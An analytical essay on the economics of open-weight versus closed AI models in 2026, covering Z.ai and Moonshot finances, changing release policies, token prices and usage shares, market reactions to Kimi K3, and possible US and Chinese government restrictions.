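Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its accounts are public. In the first half of the year it took in 954 million yuan (about $140 million), five times as much as a year earlier, and spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was 26.4 percent (Li, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). That left about 252 million yuan, or 12 percent of what it spent on research and development.

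Sales then accelerated. In August Z.ai announced annualized revenue of $1.6 billion from its online platform. That figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). August alone brought in about 900 million yuan, almost as much as the first half of the year. Six months at that level with the same margin would yield about 1.4 billion yuan, two-thirds of what Z.ai spent on research in the first half. But August may have been unusually good because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 that month, and its research spending is also rising.

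For now, Z.ai relies on investors. In July it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), enough to pay for more than six years of research at its first-half rate of spending. Moonshot's annualized revenue was $300 million in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It raised over $2 billion in May and another $3.5 billion in July, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). Together, the two rounds equal about 18 years of sales at the June rate. Moonshot has since applied to list in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion more, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

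Such sums can pay for several more generations of models, but investors may not keep providing them. Z.ai's shares cost HK$116 at the listing in January, briefly reached HK$2,980 in June and ended August at HK$1,195. Shareholders who paid the June price will want profits, and a company may decide that the quickest way to make them is to charge for exclusive access to its models.

### Companies that changed their minds

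OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. It attributed the change to the risk of misuse. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that some observers saw a commercial motive, since the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful.

Meta was the best-known publisher of open weights from 2023 to 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue because the company did not sell access to models. But Llama 4 disappointed many developers in 2025. Meta then spent heavily on a new research team, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. The first Muse Spark models were closed, even though advertising still paid for Meta's research. Meta partly reversed course in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open.

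Alibaba published many smaller Qwen models but usually sold its largest ones only through its cloud service. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) surveyed 17 Chinese models, all of them open, and 42 American ones, 64 percent of them closed. The survey must therefore have left out Alibaba's closed flagships, which makes Chinese companies look more consistently open than they were.

Alibaba changed course the weekend after Moonshot announced K3. It promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8, whose largest version has 2.4 trillion weights, and on 15 August it announced the release of the series, according to TMTPost's *阿里巴巴正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型*. The timing suggests that competition between open-weight developers contributed to the decision, since Alibaba had less to gain by keeping its model closed once Moonshot had promised to give away one of that size.

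A company that is behind loses little by publishing its model's weights, since few customers would pay a premium for the model anyway, but a company that takes the lead gives up much more. OpenAI and Alibaba fit this pattern fairly well, but Meta closed its models while it was behind, apparently in the hope of catching up.

### How far open models push prices down

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview cost about 27 times as much. Kimi K3's price advantage was much smaller, according to Taboga's figures for July 2026. The last column gives the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

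| Model | Weights | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

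K3's output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29 percent less because it produced about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in Taboga's comparison. The cheapest model was closed, so closed developers can undercut each other without competition from open ones.

Some open-weight developers have started charging more. In August DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. Z.ai's average price roughly doubled between January and August. Other companies can still host a published model for less if its licence allows it, so the developer cannot raise prices as freely as a closed laboratory. K3's licence weakens this competition, which also reduces the pressure on the leaders' prices.

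### Most of the tokens, less of the money

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models. Taboga estimated its weekly traffic at three dates. The closed models in the table are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four laboratories | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
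| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories lost most of their share in six months even though their traffic nearly tripled, because everyone else's grew almost sixteenfold. In August, eight of the ten most used models by token volume were open, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

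Tokens are a poor measure of income, because a closed model's tokens usually cost more. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter traffic between May and September 2025, when the average price was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If the same prices had applied in July 2026, and if all the remaining traffic had gone to open models, the four laboratories would have received this share of the spending:

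0.23 × 1.86 / (0.23 × 1.86 + 0.77 × 0.23) = 0.71

If closed models were only three times as expensive, the share would be 47 percent. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Even then, at 2025 prices, the 5 percent left to closed models would bring in about 30 percent of the revenue.

OpenRouter also covers a small and unusual part of the market. It handles 58 trillion tokens a week, or about 8 trillion a day, a fifth of what the hosting company Fireworks alone was processing by August. Its customers can switch models easily, which makes them more likely to try a cheap one. Its figures exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude and companies that buy directly from a laboratory.

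In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, which Mozilla blames on a lack of good tools rather than the models. Closed laboratories sell programming tools, security guarantees and support along with their models, and a customer who has built a product around these can't switch easily. Large savings can still make switching worthwhile. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

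### What investors made of R1 and K3

Stock markets fell after the releases of R1 and K3, but different companies lost the most each time. Taboga measured price changes from 24 to 27 January 2025 for R1 and from 15 to 17 July 2026 for K3.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
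| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not listed | −35.1% |

DeepSeek had reported unusually low training costs, and investors concluded that the world might need fewer chips. Moonshot did not report unusually low costs for K3. Taboga thinks investors saw Moonshot as one more supplier of near-frontier models, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else. Z.ai had made the leading open-weight model until then. Alibaba lost very little.

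Other news could have moved markets in both periods, including company results and, in July, renewed conflict between the United States and Iran, so Taboga does not claim that the two models caused these changes. If his reading is right, though, a strong open model threatens other open-weight developers more than it threatens the leaders. Futures linked to Anthropic's shares fell by only 1.8 percent and those linked to OpenAI's by 5 percent, but these contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may be a poor guide.

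Björkegren looked for a wider pattern in American government bonds around 47 model releases. Over the 15 trading days either side of a release, the median yield on long-term bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open ones. Investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but the sample is small and other events may explain the difference.

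### Do cheap followers slow the leaders down?

Dean Ball of OpenAI called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and Interconnects agrees with this part of his argument. Open models reduce the profits closed laboratories can make, which leaves them less to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund them.

Suppose a laboratory charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 serving them. If competition forces the price down to $7, its gross profit falls from $6 to $3, so it has to sell twice as many tokens to keep its research budget. It then needs twice as many chips to serve them, and it can't use those chips for experiments.

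So far, growing demand seems to have made up for lower prices. Nvidia's revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026, after R1 had supposedly shown that developers needed fewer chips. The four laboratories' traffic on OpenRouter grew 39-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. Ball could still be right, because the laboratories might have grown even faster without open competitors. Interconnects itself doubts that the effect will keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

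Even a real slowdown by the leader would close the gap slowly. In the earlier model of effective compute, the leader had ten times as much as the follower, both grew 24-fold a year, and the lag was 8.7 months. If lost profits cut the leader's growth to 20-fold a year while the follower kept growing 24-fold, the lag would fall to 8.5 months after one year and 7.8 after two. The follower would probably slow down too, since it copies many of the leader's methods.

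The opposite claim is that followers push the leaders to advance. Days after Moonshot announced K3, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and Google released new models too. But no laboratory can train a model in a few days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 nearly ready. At most, K3 made Anthropic release it sooner. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back finished models for such moments, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. An earlier release widens the gap between released models but doesn't make the laboratory more capable.

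Over longer periods, competition from open models may push the leading labs to invest more. This effect is hard to separate from competition among those labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have strong reasons to outdo each other even if nobody published weights.

The leading laboratories can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic at first did with Mythos Preview. Followers then cannot train on the model's answers or study how it behaves, while the laboratory can still use it for its own research. This narrows the gap between publicly available models, though open models may be falling further behind the best closed model. But withholding a model means giving up sales, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. Cheap open models add to the cost of waiting because they push down the prices of a laboratory's older models, so it needs a better one to sell.

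### What governments could change

American officials have considered several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models. An Axios report quoted by Interconnects said that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from access to them without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Mozilla reported that by September 2026 Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from using AI from countries such as China, but Congress had not passed it by August.

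Companies have lobbied on both sides. Nvidia's July letter, which most American AI laboratories signed, warned against broad restrictions. In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, argued that the leaders of American laboratories would not lobby against open weights unless they were worried about the competition. Krikorian has a stake in the debate because Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

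An American ban would end Moonshot's hopes of a share of American cloud companies' income, which is one of its reasons for publishing weights. People would still have the weights they had already downloaded, and Moonshot could still publish more. Customers who obeyed the ban would have to switch to weaker American models such as Ergo.

China's government has more direct power over supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a website, app or API. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

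These terms favor open releases over other exports, which fits Xi's speech. Still, the government could refuse even a simplified licence or take months to grant it. In Interconnects' view, Chinese officials have allowed open releases because they do not consider today's models very dangerous. If they changed their minds about a future model, they could use the licensing system to keep its weights from leaving the country.

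### Will companies keep publishing?

The case for expecting more releases is that they serve so many different interests. Moonshot needs other companies' chips to reach customers, Nvidia and Amazon gain whenever someone runs a model, and the Chinese government wants Chinese AI to spread. The developers have also raised enough money to continue for some time. And open models would survive even if most of these companies stopped. If five developers each had a 70 percent chance of publishing a near-frontier model next year, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

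1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.998

But the developers' decisions are linked. Of the five leading open-weight developers, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all answer to the Chinese government, and Moonshot and Z.ai also depend on the same Hong Kong investors. A change of policy or a market crash could affect several at once. The lag also depends on which developers stop publishing. If Amazon had been the only open-weight developer still publishing on 3 December, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

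Companies may stop releasing open-weight models once they succeed. Moonshot and Z.ai no longer need to give models away to attract attention. Their next models will probably cost more, their shareholders will want profits, and the closer a model comes to the frontier, the more customers will pay for exclusive access. Rising prices and K3's stricter licence suggest that these companies already want to earn more from their models. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba all withheld important models when they saw an advantage.

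Near-frontier releases will probably continue through 2027, given the money developers have raised and Beijing's support. Developers seem more likely to pull back gradually than to stop suddenly, because a company can delay releasing weights without losing its reputation for openness. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks. If Moonshot had offered only paid access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for six months before publishing its weights, the lag behind closed models at release would have been about eight months instead of two.
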